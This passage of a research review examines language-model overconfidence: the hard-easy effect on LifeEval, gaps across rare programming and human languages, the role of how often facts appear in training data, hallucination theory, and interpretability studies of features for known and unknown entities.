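The LifeEval questions, which Michael and colleagues designed themselves, come closest to isolating difficulty. Each one gives an American's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the true probability. If the guess is $g$ and the permitted error is $r$ years, it is

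$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i\, q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person reaches age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. The models guessed well. Their average chance of success was 53%, and the best possible guesses would have reached only 57%. How hard a question was therefore depended almost entirely on the question itself.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The same models went from overconfident by 24.6 points to underconfident by 11.5 points.

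A one-year margin is no newer to a model than a 20-year margin. The subject, the wording and the knowledge required are the same, so the change in overconfidence must come from difficulty. A straight line through the two results is

$$\text{confidence} = 0.29 + 0.56 \times \text{true probability}$$

This is close to the hypothetical formula, although the model it describes is calibrated at 66% instead of 90%. Luck can't produce the slope here as it can on a short test, because the life tables give the true probability without sampling error. The ends of the scale could still contribute to the slope, since an estimate of a 9.6% chance can be at most 9.6 points too low.

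LifeEval is also more informative about in-advance confidence than most tests in which models answer first, because guessing 78 doesn't reveal when the person will die. A perfect forecaster would therefore state almost the same probability before and after guessing.

Michael and colleagues found the hard-easy effect just as clear in responses whose written reasoning showed no sign of the official life tables. To measure the effect, they calculated how much overconfidence rises when the best possible chance of success falls by one point. For GPT-4o, the rise was 0.60 points both on all questions and on the 706 without signs of memorisation. For Claude Haiku 3, it was 1.00 and 0.99. Memorised tables are therefore not necessary for the effect. However, LifeEval still doesn't test novelty, because even a model that has never seen the tables has read a great deal about how long people live.

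The effect averaged 0.73 in the chat models and 0.17 in the reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3 hardly adjusted its confidence to the permitted error, while DeepSeek-R1 adjusted almost fully, with an effect of 0.05. But 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses showed strong signs of memorised tables, and only 45 of its 751 responses showed none, so it is hard to say how well the model would adjust without memorised tables.

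### Judging difficulty before an attempt

Estimates made before an attempt could be even less sensitive to difficulty, because the model has less information. In *Wrong and More Confident*, which used a graduate economics exam, models rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 10 without solving it. Their ratings distinguished the very hardest tasks from the rest, but barely tracked their success rates on the others. This suggests that the models had little information for adjusting their estimates, but it doesn't show how overconfident they were, because a difficulty rating isn't a probability.

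In the advance predictions for command-line tasks, by contrast, $b$ was between 0.8 and 0.9, and most of the overconfidence was a constant excess. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain all of the overconfidence, even on public tasks.

Training a model to state calibrated confidence doesn't necessarily remove the effect of difficulty. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, a model trained this way on mathematics was underconfident on the easier MATH-500 problems and overconfident on the harder MinervaMath and AIME 2026 problems, although all three sets are mathematics. It was also severely overconfident on three sets outside mathematics, but success rates differed between the sets, so this result can't show how much the change of subject added.

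### Thirty-seven programming languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) directly connects overconfidence with the rarity of a programming language. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate it. Six models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and o1, answered multiple-choice questions about 37 languages. Most languages had 1,000 questions, but the rarest had as few as 90.

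The study measured confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, a model output a number between 0 and 1 along with each answer, so this estimate came after the attempt. For relative confidence, the model compared two questions before attempting either and selected the one it was more confident of answering. Elo and TrueSkill, two systems for rating players in games, then converted these comparisons into a score for each question.

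According to the paper, models were most overconfident in programming languages where they performed poorly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript, they were better calibrated or even underconfident. The paper also reports that overconfidence correlated with a language's rarity, with rank correlations of 0.80, 0.74 and 0.68 using three rankings of language popularity.

These results fit the claim, but they also fit a pure difficulty effect. Models performed worst in the rare languages, and low accuracy is enough to produce overconfidence if confidence doesn't fall as much as accuracy does. The study doesn't compare rare and common languages in which a model is equally accurate. It raises the possibility of a purely statistical effect, such as regression to the mean, but doesn't test for it.

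The correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem. They relate rarity to perceived performance, which is the model's confidence, rather than to overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy. Depending on which way the rankings run, a positive correlation means that models are more confident in rare languages or more confident in popular ones. Greater confidence in popular languages would be reasonable, since models do better in them. The reported p-values also fit samples of roughly 10 to 20 languages, not 37, so the rarest languages may be missing.

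In other tables, "overestimation" means absolute confidence minus relative confidence. It has a rank correlation of 0.78 with accuracy, so it is higher where models do well, the opposite of a Dunning-Kruger effect. The paper acknowledges this when discussing the table, but elsewhere cites the same kind of correlation as a measure of the effect's strength. One table also gives identical numbers for the comparison between languages and the comparison between models, including a p-value of about 0.00000002. That p-value is plausible for 37 languages but impossible for a correlation of this size among six models.

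Relative confidence can't be compared with accuracy because it isn't a probability. The method rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly and its rescaled scores average 0.5. Subtracting its accuracy from that average would make it look underconfident by 45 points, even if it can judge its own ability perfectly. A weak model with a 20% chance on each question and the same average score would look overconfident by 30 points. This rescaling alone could explain the finding that stronger models look underconfident when measured by relative confidence.

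The plots of absolute confidence avoid these problems, so models may well be more overconfident in rare languages. It is still unknown whether they are more overconfident there than on equally hard questions about Python.

### The same questions in other human languages

Translation offers a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can ask the same question in a common language and in a rare one. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that models were less well calibrated in languages with little training data and in languages structurally unlike English. These studies all measure confidence in an answer, not estimates made in advance.

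*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compares 25 models on matched questions in English and other languages. In English, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by only 0.4 points, although individual models ranged from 6.4 points underconfident to 5.7 points overconfident. Outside English, confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy. The gap was in the direction of overconfidence in 301 of 325 model-language pairs, including all 25 models in Arabic, Swahili and Thai. Even the five models that were underconfident in English shifted towards overconfidence.

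This is some of the best evidence for both halves of the claim, since the models were well calibrated on average in the most familiar language and overconfident in others. But the difficulty formula predicts the same result. If $b$ is 0.5, confidence falls half as much as accuracy, whatever makes the questions harder. Translating a question preserves its content but changes the model's chance of answering it correctly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare the translated questions with English ones that the models answer correctly just as often.

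The drop in AUROC suggests more than a general shift in confidence. AUROC fell from 0.889 in English to 0.867 on average, and from 0.895 to 0.853 in Tamil. A user who wanted 95% of accepted answers to be correct could accept 85% of answers in English but only 60% in Tamil. The formula alone doesn't predict that confidence would separate right from wrong answers less well, though a different mix of hard and easy questions could cause this.

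Larger gaps between languages also come with larger drops in accuracy. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) has three sets of results comparing groups of high-resource languages, which have a lot of text available, with groups of low-resource ones.

| | Accuracy, high-resource | Accuracy, low-resource | ECE, high-resource | ECE, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 34% | 15% | 0.30 | 0.39 |
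| Second set | 55% | 35% | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Third set | 56% | 30% | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Calibration error was 6 to 10 points higher in the low-resource languages, but accuracy was also 20 to 26 points lower. The third set had the largest fall in accuracy but the smallest rise in calibration error, so the drop in accuracy doesn't fully predict how much calibration worsens.

A language's rarity doesn't reliably predict overconfidence either. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measures how often answers that express strong certainty are wrong. For GPT-4o, the rate was 11% in English and higher in every other language tested. The highest rate, 18%, was in Mandarin, a widely spoken language. This rate also rises when a model makes more mistakes, so it doesn't separate confidence from accuracy as a measure of overconfidence would.

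### Low confidence on unusual tasks

Neither difficulty nor novelty explains every case. The unknowable questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) were both hard and unfamiliar, so the difficulty formula and the novelty claim would each predict overconfidence. However, the stronger models were underconfident on these questions.

An informal report by one forum author describes a much larger underestimate. Claude Opus 4.5 had to multiply pairs of numbers by hand, starting with three digits each and rising to 14, and state its confidence before each problem. With a plain prompt, it gave up on the larger problems and solved 4 of 12. When the prompt required it to attempt every problem and check each result by a second method, it solved all 12, although it had still given itself less than a 1% chance on the largest ones.

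This evidence is weak: the author ran each condition four times and discarded one run as an outlier, and the forum rejected the post under a rule against work that relies on language models. If the result holds up, it shows that a model can greatly overestimate a task's difficulty and that its success rate depends on the instructions. An estimate below 1% was close to correct under the plain prompt, where the model didn't finish the large problems, but badly wrong under the stricter prompt.

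### Matching tasks by success rate

The missing experiment would compare familiar and novel tasks that a model solves equally often. Researchers would first run the model many times on each task to measure its success rate $s$. In separate sessions, they would ask for its confidence before any attempt. The effect of novelty at each level of difficulty would then be

$$\Delta(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid s, \text{novel}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid s, \text{familiar}\,]$$

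where $p$ is the stated confidence. By the hypothetical formula, a model that solves half of its familiar tasks states a confidence of 0.70. If it also states 0.70 on novel tasks that it solves half the time, difficulty explains all of its overconfidence. If it states 0.80, novelty adds 0.10. If it states 0.60, the model makes some allowance for novelty, though not enough to be calibrated.

Juslin and colleagues reviewed 130 sets of results from people answering general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. In 95 sets, researchers had selected the questions deliberately or in an unspecified way, and in 35 they had drawn them at random from a defined group, such as all the countries of the world. Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds, but people answered only 64% of the selected questions correctly, against 72% of the random ones. Critics replied that the selected questions were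 simply harder, so Juslin and colleagues matched hard sets from both groups at 65% correct. People were still overconfident by 10 points on the selected questions and by only 5 on the random ones. Difficulty therefore explained only part of the original difference, and it could likewise explain only part of language models' overconfidence on unfamiliar tasks.

The precedent also shows why the new experiment must choose its questions carefully. If the novel questions come from an exam that keeps only questions models get wrong, and the familiar ones come from ordinary use, a difference in confidence could be due to how the questions were selected rather than to their novelty.

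Matching novel and familiar tasks by difficulty can go wrong if researchers estimate success rates from too few attempts. Suppose that true success rates average 30% on the novel tasks and 70% on the familiar ones, with the same moderate spread around each average (beta distributions with parameters 3 and 7, and 7 and 3). Researchers pick tasks of both kinds that the model solved in three of four attempts. The model will have reached that score by luck on many of the novel tasks, so their expected true success rate is only 43%, compared with 71% for the familiar tasks. A calibrated model would therefore seem much less confident on novel tasks of apparently equal difficulty, and this could hide a real tendency towards overconfidence on novel tasks. With 24 successes in 32 attempts, the expected rates are closer, at 64% and 74%. Researchers could estimate the remaining difference by running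 new attempts on the matched tasks.

Statistical adjustment for accuracy can't fully replace matching. Juslin and colleagues avoided the usual adjustment because the hard-easy effect was steeper for selected questions than for random ones, so one correction wouldn't have suited both. The same problem would arise if a model's confidence changed less with accuracy on novel tasks than on familiar ones.

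If stated confidence varies with a standard deviation of 20 points among tasks of equal difficulty, the experiment would need about 250 familiar tasks and 250 unfamiliar ones to detect a 5-point effect of novelty with 80% probability. For coding agents, measuring the chance of success with 32 attempts at each task would take 16,000 runs. A version of LifeEval would need far fewer, because each guess would have a known probability of success. Researchers could ask about a population whose life tables they hold privately, then choose the permitted error so that the model's own guesses have the same chance of success as its guesses about Americans.

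## Does frequency in the training data make a model confident?

One fact may appear thousands of times in a language model's pretraining data and another only once. The model may reasonably be more confident about the frequent fact, because it probably also gets that fact right more often. Let $a(n)$ be the model's accuracy on facts that appear $n$ times in its training data, and let $p(n)$ be its mean confidence on them. Its overconfidence is then $o(n) = p(n) - a(n)$.

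Familiarity is a misleading cue only if it raises confidence more than accuracy, so that overconfidence, $o(n)$, grows with a fact's frequency, $n$. If models are instead overconfident on novel tasks, $o(n)$ should shrink as facts become more frequent. Researchers have clearly shown that accuracy rises with frequency. They have found a less consistent rise in confidence, and very little evidence that confidence rises more than accuracy.

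### Frequent facts and correct answers

Two early studies established that frequency affects accuracy. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that models answered more accurately when there were more of them. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views to measure popularity and found a similar pattern with PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects.

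Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed the effect through the pretraining of OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages at successive stages and counted the documents containing both parts of a fact, such as France and Paris. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of correct recall was already 0.95 after 30,000 training steps, and it was 0.93 after 400,000.

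Counts are less useful for predicting whether the model knows a particular fact. For each language, Liu and colleagues used a rule that predicts correct recall if the count is above a threshold. Even with the best threshold, the rule was right for only 60% to 84% of facts, depending on the language. In English it was right for 82%, but the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting success would have done almost as well. The rule did worst in languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as Spanish and French, where the model could recall some rare facts because their English versions were common.

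### Why a calibrated model gets birthdays wrong

Even a calibrated model should make errors on rare facts, according to a theory by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. For a base model, which has had pretraining but no further training, the result is roughly

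$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \delta - \varepsilon$$

Here $s$ is the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. The model's miscalibration is $\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ stands for terms that become small when there are many facts and many possible wrong answers.

Singletons matter because they reveal how many facts are missing. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them (20%) are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't contain that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source therefore also has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. A model can only guess this person's birthday, and with 365 equally likely dates it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Its error rate is then

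$$0.20 \times \frac{364}{365} \approx 0.20$$

This holds even if the model remembers every birthday it has seen, including the 200 singletons, because the errors are about people who never appeared in the training data.

The example assumes that birthdays follow no pattern, that the model always gives a date and that questions come from the same source as the training statements. If the other 800 statements cover 40 celebrities, with 20 statements each, 200 of the 240 people in the data appear only once. If the last assumption fails because users ask about random members of the public instead of people who get written about, far more questions will be about people who appear once or never, and the error rate will be much higher than 20%.

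In this theory, calibration refers to the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text, not the confidence it states when asked. A calibrated base model gives each possible birthday of a stranger a probability of about 0.3%. The date it produces is almost certainly wrong, but the model isn't overconfident. The theory therefore explains why models make errors on rare facts, but it doesn't predict that base models are overconfident about them.

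### How grading can disturb calibration

Overconfidence can arise in later training. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Guessing a stranger's birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while declining scores zero, so a model trained to do well on such tests learns to guess. Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. As with the one-dollar contracts, the penalty determines how likely success must be to justify an attempt, and here the chance must exceed $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

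Training for the usual score can also change the model's probabilities. Suppose a base model gives three possible answers calibrated probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If it picks answers at those rates, it is right $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 34\%$ of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it is right 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 1. If it reaches 1, the model always gives the same answer and is overconfident by 60 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, whose expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after reinforcement learning.

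This kind of training would barely affect confidence in frequent facts. The probability the model assigns to a celebrity's correct birthday can rise only from 0.99 to 1, but the probability it assigns to a stranger's can rise from 0.003 to nearly 1. Overconfidence would then be greatest on rare facts, as the claim about novel tasks predicts, even though the model had no false sense of familiarity.

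### Frequency and the probability of an answer

The most direct evidence on confidence comes from Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*. They asked six models, including ChatGPT and several from the Llama and Qwen families, who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence after each answer, as the average probability of its tokens. They couldn't see the models' training data, so they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer. For films and songs, confidence rose with this count in every model, with rank correlations of 0.17 to 0.61 after adjusting for the popularity of the subject and of the answer. For birthplaces, the correlations were only −0.04 to 0.19, perhaps because few articles mention both a player and the city.

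Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how easily added text changes a model's answers. If a prompt says that Harry hugged Voldemort, a model may still treat them as enemies because its training data contains so much about them, but it has no such background for two unknown people called Susie and Alia. In the one Pythia model that Du and colleagues examined closely, answers about entities that were frequent in the training data changed less. This would make sense if the model's probability was already concentrated on one answer for familiar names, though they didn't test whether that answer was correct.

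In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama and Claude models up to ten rounds of detailed feedback on wrong answers, but the models often still failed to correct them. Neither the frequency of the entities in the pretraining data nor the models' confidence explained these failures.

In *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models*, Parashar, Chagi and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion models gave rare tokens lower probabilities. These models fill in hidden tokens throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. But the study measured the probability of the correct token, which mixes accuracy with confidence, and counted tokens in data used for later training, not in pretraining data.

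In *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, Tzach, Gross and colleagues (2025) trained a small BERT model to predict hidden tokens and then to classify texts. The model predicted frequent tokens more accurately, but its confidence in a text's category didn't depend on how accurately it predicted the tokens in that text. Familiar words therefore don't necessarily make a model more confident about the task as a whole.

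### Estimating uncertainty from corpus counts

If frequency predicts accuracy, researchers might be able to estimate a model's uncertainty from its training data alone. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*. They counted how often short word sequences from each question and answer appear in the RedPajama models' 1.3 trillion tokens of training data. On general-knowledge questions, the counts for the question separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer separated them better.

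On sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, combining the two raised the best classifier's accuracy from 77.6% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 64% to 73% on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The NQ-Open results varied by several points between runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain. Very common answers were often wrong, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to memorised or formulaic phrases.

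*QuCo-RAG* (2025) describes a system that looks up documents when two names in a model's claim never occur together in the training data. A count of zero is a strong warning, but a higher count doesn't show that the claim is right. An actor and a film may appear together many times even though the actor didn't direct it. In about 59% to 68% of the errors the system missed, the names occurred together but the stated relation was wrong. When the system also checked whether the names occurred in a phrase with that relation, the share of errors it caught rose from about 50% to between 77% and 81%.

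A simple count can predict whether a model will answer correctly about as well as the model's own judgement. Ni and colleagues asked models to judge whether they could answer each question correctly, and these judgements matched the results 63% of the time. A rule based only on how well known the question's subject is, measured by the number of languages in which it has a linked Wikipedia page, matched the results 65% of the time. A user could apply this rule before the model answers. It did better than the models' judgements on films and songs but worse on basketball players.

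### Tracing stated confidence to training text

A model could also learn to state high confidence from texts that have nothing to do with the question. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for such texts in the training data of OLMo and Llama models. Each model answered a question and then gave the probability that its answer was correct. Each time, the researchers retrieved ten training texts worded like the question and answer, and ten worded like the confidence request and the stated probability.

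They then estimated each text's influence by comparing two adjustments to the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent input tokens. The first was the adjustment that training on the text would make, and the second was the one that would make the model's whole exchange, including its stated confidence, more likely. The more closely the two pointed in the same direction, the greater the estimated influence.

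In OLMo2-13B, texts about the question's subject had more influence than texts about confidence in about 44% of the comparisons. The figure was about 59% in OLMo2-7B and 54% in the older OLMo-7B. In one example, OLMo-7B was asked the genre of Foxy Brown and was strongly influenced by texts that merely contained words such as "confidence". Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

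That conclusion goes further than the results. The influence scores don't show whether a text raised or lowered the stated confidence, and the researchers didn't compare the scores with overconfidence. The result also depends on how the scores are summarized. For OLMo2-13B, the most influential text was usually about confidence, but texts about the subject had a higher average influence. The search matched words instead of meanings and covered only 20 texts at a time from each body of training data, so it could easily have missed the most influential texts. The search also didn't measure how often a fact appears, so it can't show whether frequent facts lead to higher stated confidence.

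### When a wrong answer is famous

The best evidence that familiarity might lead models to wrong answers comes from the errors that Ni and colleagues collected. When ChatGPT got a basketball player's birthplace wrong, it tended to name a famous city. Its typical wrong answer had 186 linked Wikipedia pages, compared with 75 for the correct birthplace. But on films, its typical wrong answer was less famous than the correct director, with 5 linked pages compared with 21. In the other five models, the wrong answer was more popular than the correct one in 48% to 64% of errors on films and 44% to 60% on songs, close to the half we might expect by chance. For birthplaces, the share was 69% to 79%.

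Ni and colleagues also found that, among wrong answers about films and songs, confidence was higher when the answer appeared more often alongside the subject of the question. The rank correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66. They found no such relationship for birthplaces, where the preference for famous answers was strongest.

A correlation between frequency and confidence among wrong answers doesn't show that a model is overconfident, because even a perfectly calibrated model would produce one. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about famous films with 90% confidence and gets 90 right, and answers 100 about obscure films with 30% confidence and gets 30 right. It isn't overconfident about either group, but it is 90% confident in its 10 wrong answers about famous films and only 30% confident in its 70 wrong answers about obscure ones.

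Comparing mean confidence with accuracy avoids this problem. The table averages the six models' results on each set.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 53% | 87% | 34 |
| Songs | 31% | 84% | 52 |
| Basketball players | 13% | 76% | 63 |

From films to basketball players, the subjects of the questions become less well known and the correct answers become better known. Overconfidence was greatest for basketball players, so obscure subjects or famous answers may inflate confidence. But accuracy also fell by 40 points while confidence fell by only 11, so difficulty alone could also explain the result, as it could for rare programming languages.

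A better test is to compare right and wrong answers given with similar confidence. If models are overconfident in familiar answers, the wrong answers in such a group should be the more familiar ones. Ni and colleagues did this for the five open models by dividing the answers into quarters by confidence. In almost every group, the wrong answers appeared less often alongside the subject of the question than the right ones. At a given level of confidence, answers more strongly associated with the subject were more likely to be correct, so the models seem to have relied on this association too little.

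The popularity of the answer alone gives some support to the idea of a misleading cue. On films, wrong answers from Qwen2-7B were more popular than right ones in all four quarters, and those from Llama-3-8B were more popular in three. On songs, wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B were more popular in all three quarters with enough data. But for birthplaces, right answers were more popular in every quarter. The differences are averages with no significance tests, and Wikipedia popularity is only a rough substitute for frequency in the training data.

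Ni and colleagues measured confidence by averaging the probabilities of the parts of a name, which may also favour famous names. If a model gives the first part of a director's name a probability of 0.3 and the second part 0.99, the average is 0.645, although the probability of the whole name is about 0.30. Famous people's surnames are easy to predict from their first names, so averaging could inflate confidence most for them.

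Their results on correcting the models' confidence also suggest that popularity contains information the models don't fully use. Adding popularity measures reduced mean confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254, but a standard correction without them reduced it to 0.305. In a more closely matched comparison, adding how often the answer and subject appear together hardly changed ECE (from 0.052 to 0.050) but raised AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88. A correction without popularity measures could therefore remove most of the overconfidence, and adding them mainly helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

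OLMo's training data is public, so researchers could test this more directly by counting how often names appear in it, then comparing questions about frequent and rare names that the model answers correctly equally often. If the model were more confident on the questions about frequent names, that would show that familiarity misleads it. Explaining why would require studying how the model recognises names internally.

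## How does a model recognise a familiar name, and when does that mislead it?

When a language model reads a name it saw often in training, its activations differ from those for an unknown name, even before it starts to answer. In some models, this difference helps determine whether the model answers or declines. But the difference depends mainly on the name, and the question may ask for a fact that the model never learned about the person or thing named.

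### Finding features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this difference with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j a_j \mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations at one layer, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $a_j$ is the strength of direction $\mathbf{d}_j$. Training penalises every $a_j$ above zero, so only a few directions are active on any token. These directions, called features, often correspond to something a person can describe, such as a sentiment.

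Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and tested what Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B could recall about them, such as a player's birthplace or a song's album. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers discarded the rest. For each feature $j$, they then compared the share of unknown names on which it was active with the share of known ones:

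$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

A feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.7. To find features that work for every kind of name, the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types. They ranked features for known names the same way, with the sign reversed. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top feature for known names was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the top feature for unknown names was active on the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

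The researchers also checked the features on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoffs. The models included Llama 3.1 8B, on which the researchers had repeated the search.

| | "Known" feature active | "Unknown" feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The features responded in the expected direction, but the "unknown" feature missed almost half of the new songs in the Gemma models. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of the song titles may have appeared in the training data in other contexts. They also tested whether the features merely track how predictable a word is, and found almost no correlation.

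### Switching the features on and off

To test whether a feature affects the model's behaviour, researchers can add its direction to the activations while the model is running, a method called steering:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Ferrando and colleagues set $\alpha$ to about twice the usual length of the activation vector and put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the "unknown" feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for every type of name. It also made the model decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the direction of the "unknown" feature, refusals fell sharply. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent an answer about a made-up player instead of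 declining.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features still controlled refusals in the chat model, so later training to decline questions probably used a form of recognition that the base model already had.

Part of the effect works through attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Some heads move facts from the name to the position where the answer begins. Steering with the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, and steering with the "known" feature made them attend more. The result was weaker in Gemma 2 9B, where the top "unknown" feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons.

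The features had much less influence on what the model reported about itself. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B only whether it was sure it knew a given name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering the features shifted this preference in the expected direction, but only slightly. An internal signal that controls refusals may therefore contribute little to verbalised confidence.

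The results for Llama 3.1 8B only partly matched. Adding the "unknown" feature increased refusals and removing it reduced them, but adding the "known" feature didn't reduce them.

### A default towards declining

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) proposed a fuller account of how recognition leads to an answer. They built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 30 million features and traced which features influenced which on a given prompt. They then tested the proposed links by changing activations in the original model.

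One of their prompts asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't recognise. Without the chat format, the model simply continues the sentence with a plausible sport, pickleball. In the chat format, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference in three steps:

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model tends to decline by default.
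2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the tendency to decline.
3. If the model recognises the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both groups, and the model answers.

In the Michael Batkin prompt, nothing suppresses the model's refusal. In the Michael Jordan prompt, features tied to Jordan activate the "known" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

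Contrary to the account's prediction, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most effects also required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present these successes as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as evidence of how common they are.

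### When the name is familiar but the fact is not

The same mechanism can explain a wrong answer about someone famous. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that he did not co-write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, the model responded that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

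In the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. They suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model didn't have a correct title to give. Once the model had started to answer, the most plausible title was a famous paper from Karpathy's field. When the researchers strongly inhibited these "known" features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer.

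Suppose a model bases its confidence only on whether it recognises a name, stating 90% for any question about a famous researcher and 10% for any question about an obscure one. It is right 90% of the time about where famous researchers work, 20% about the titles of their minor papers, and 10% about obscure researchers. The model is calibrated on famous researchers' workplaces and on obscure researchers, but overconfident by 70 percentage points on minor papers. With equal numbers of each kind of question, its AUROC is 0.71, so recognition looks like a useful guide. Among questions about famous researchers, however, its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives them all the same confidence.

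The claim about novel tasks would then be true for only some of them, because a model would be cautious about a completely unfamiliar subject but overconfident about an unfamiliar question on a familiar subject. Lindsey and colleagues didn't ask for confidence ratings, though, so their result explains a model's decision to answer rather than the probability it would state.

Experiments on Polish models separate recognition from correct recall more directly. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented names. In every model, the activations at the end of the question, before any answer, distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. But out of 42 famous athletes, the number described correctly in all five attempts was 0 for the smallest model and 19 for the largest.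 A more lenient standard raised these numbers to 6 and 33, so the strict grading caused some of the failures, but the smallest model still recognised far more athletes than it could describe.

Activations predicted much less consistently which famous athletes a model would describe correctly. The best result, an AUROC of 0.93 in the largest model, is suggestive at most, because results varied widely between models and grading standards.

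### How often a familiar name leads to a wrong answer

Karpathy's case is a single example, but in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked for the same kind of error among 12,293 questions. For instance, Barack Obama and Chicago often appear together in training data, which helps a model say correctly that he studied there but can also lead it to say that he was born there.

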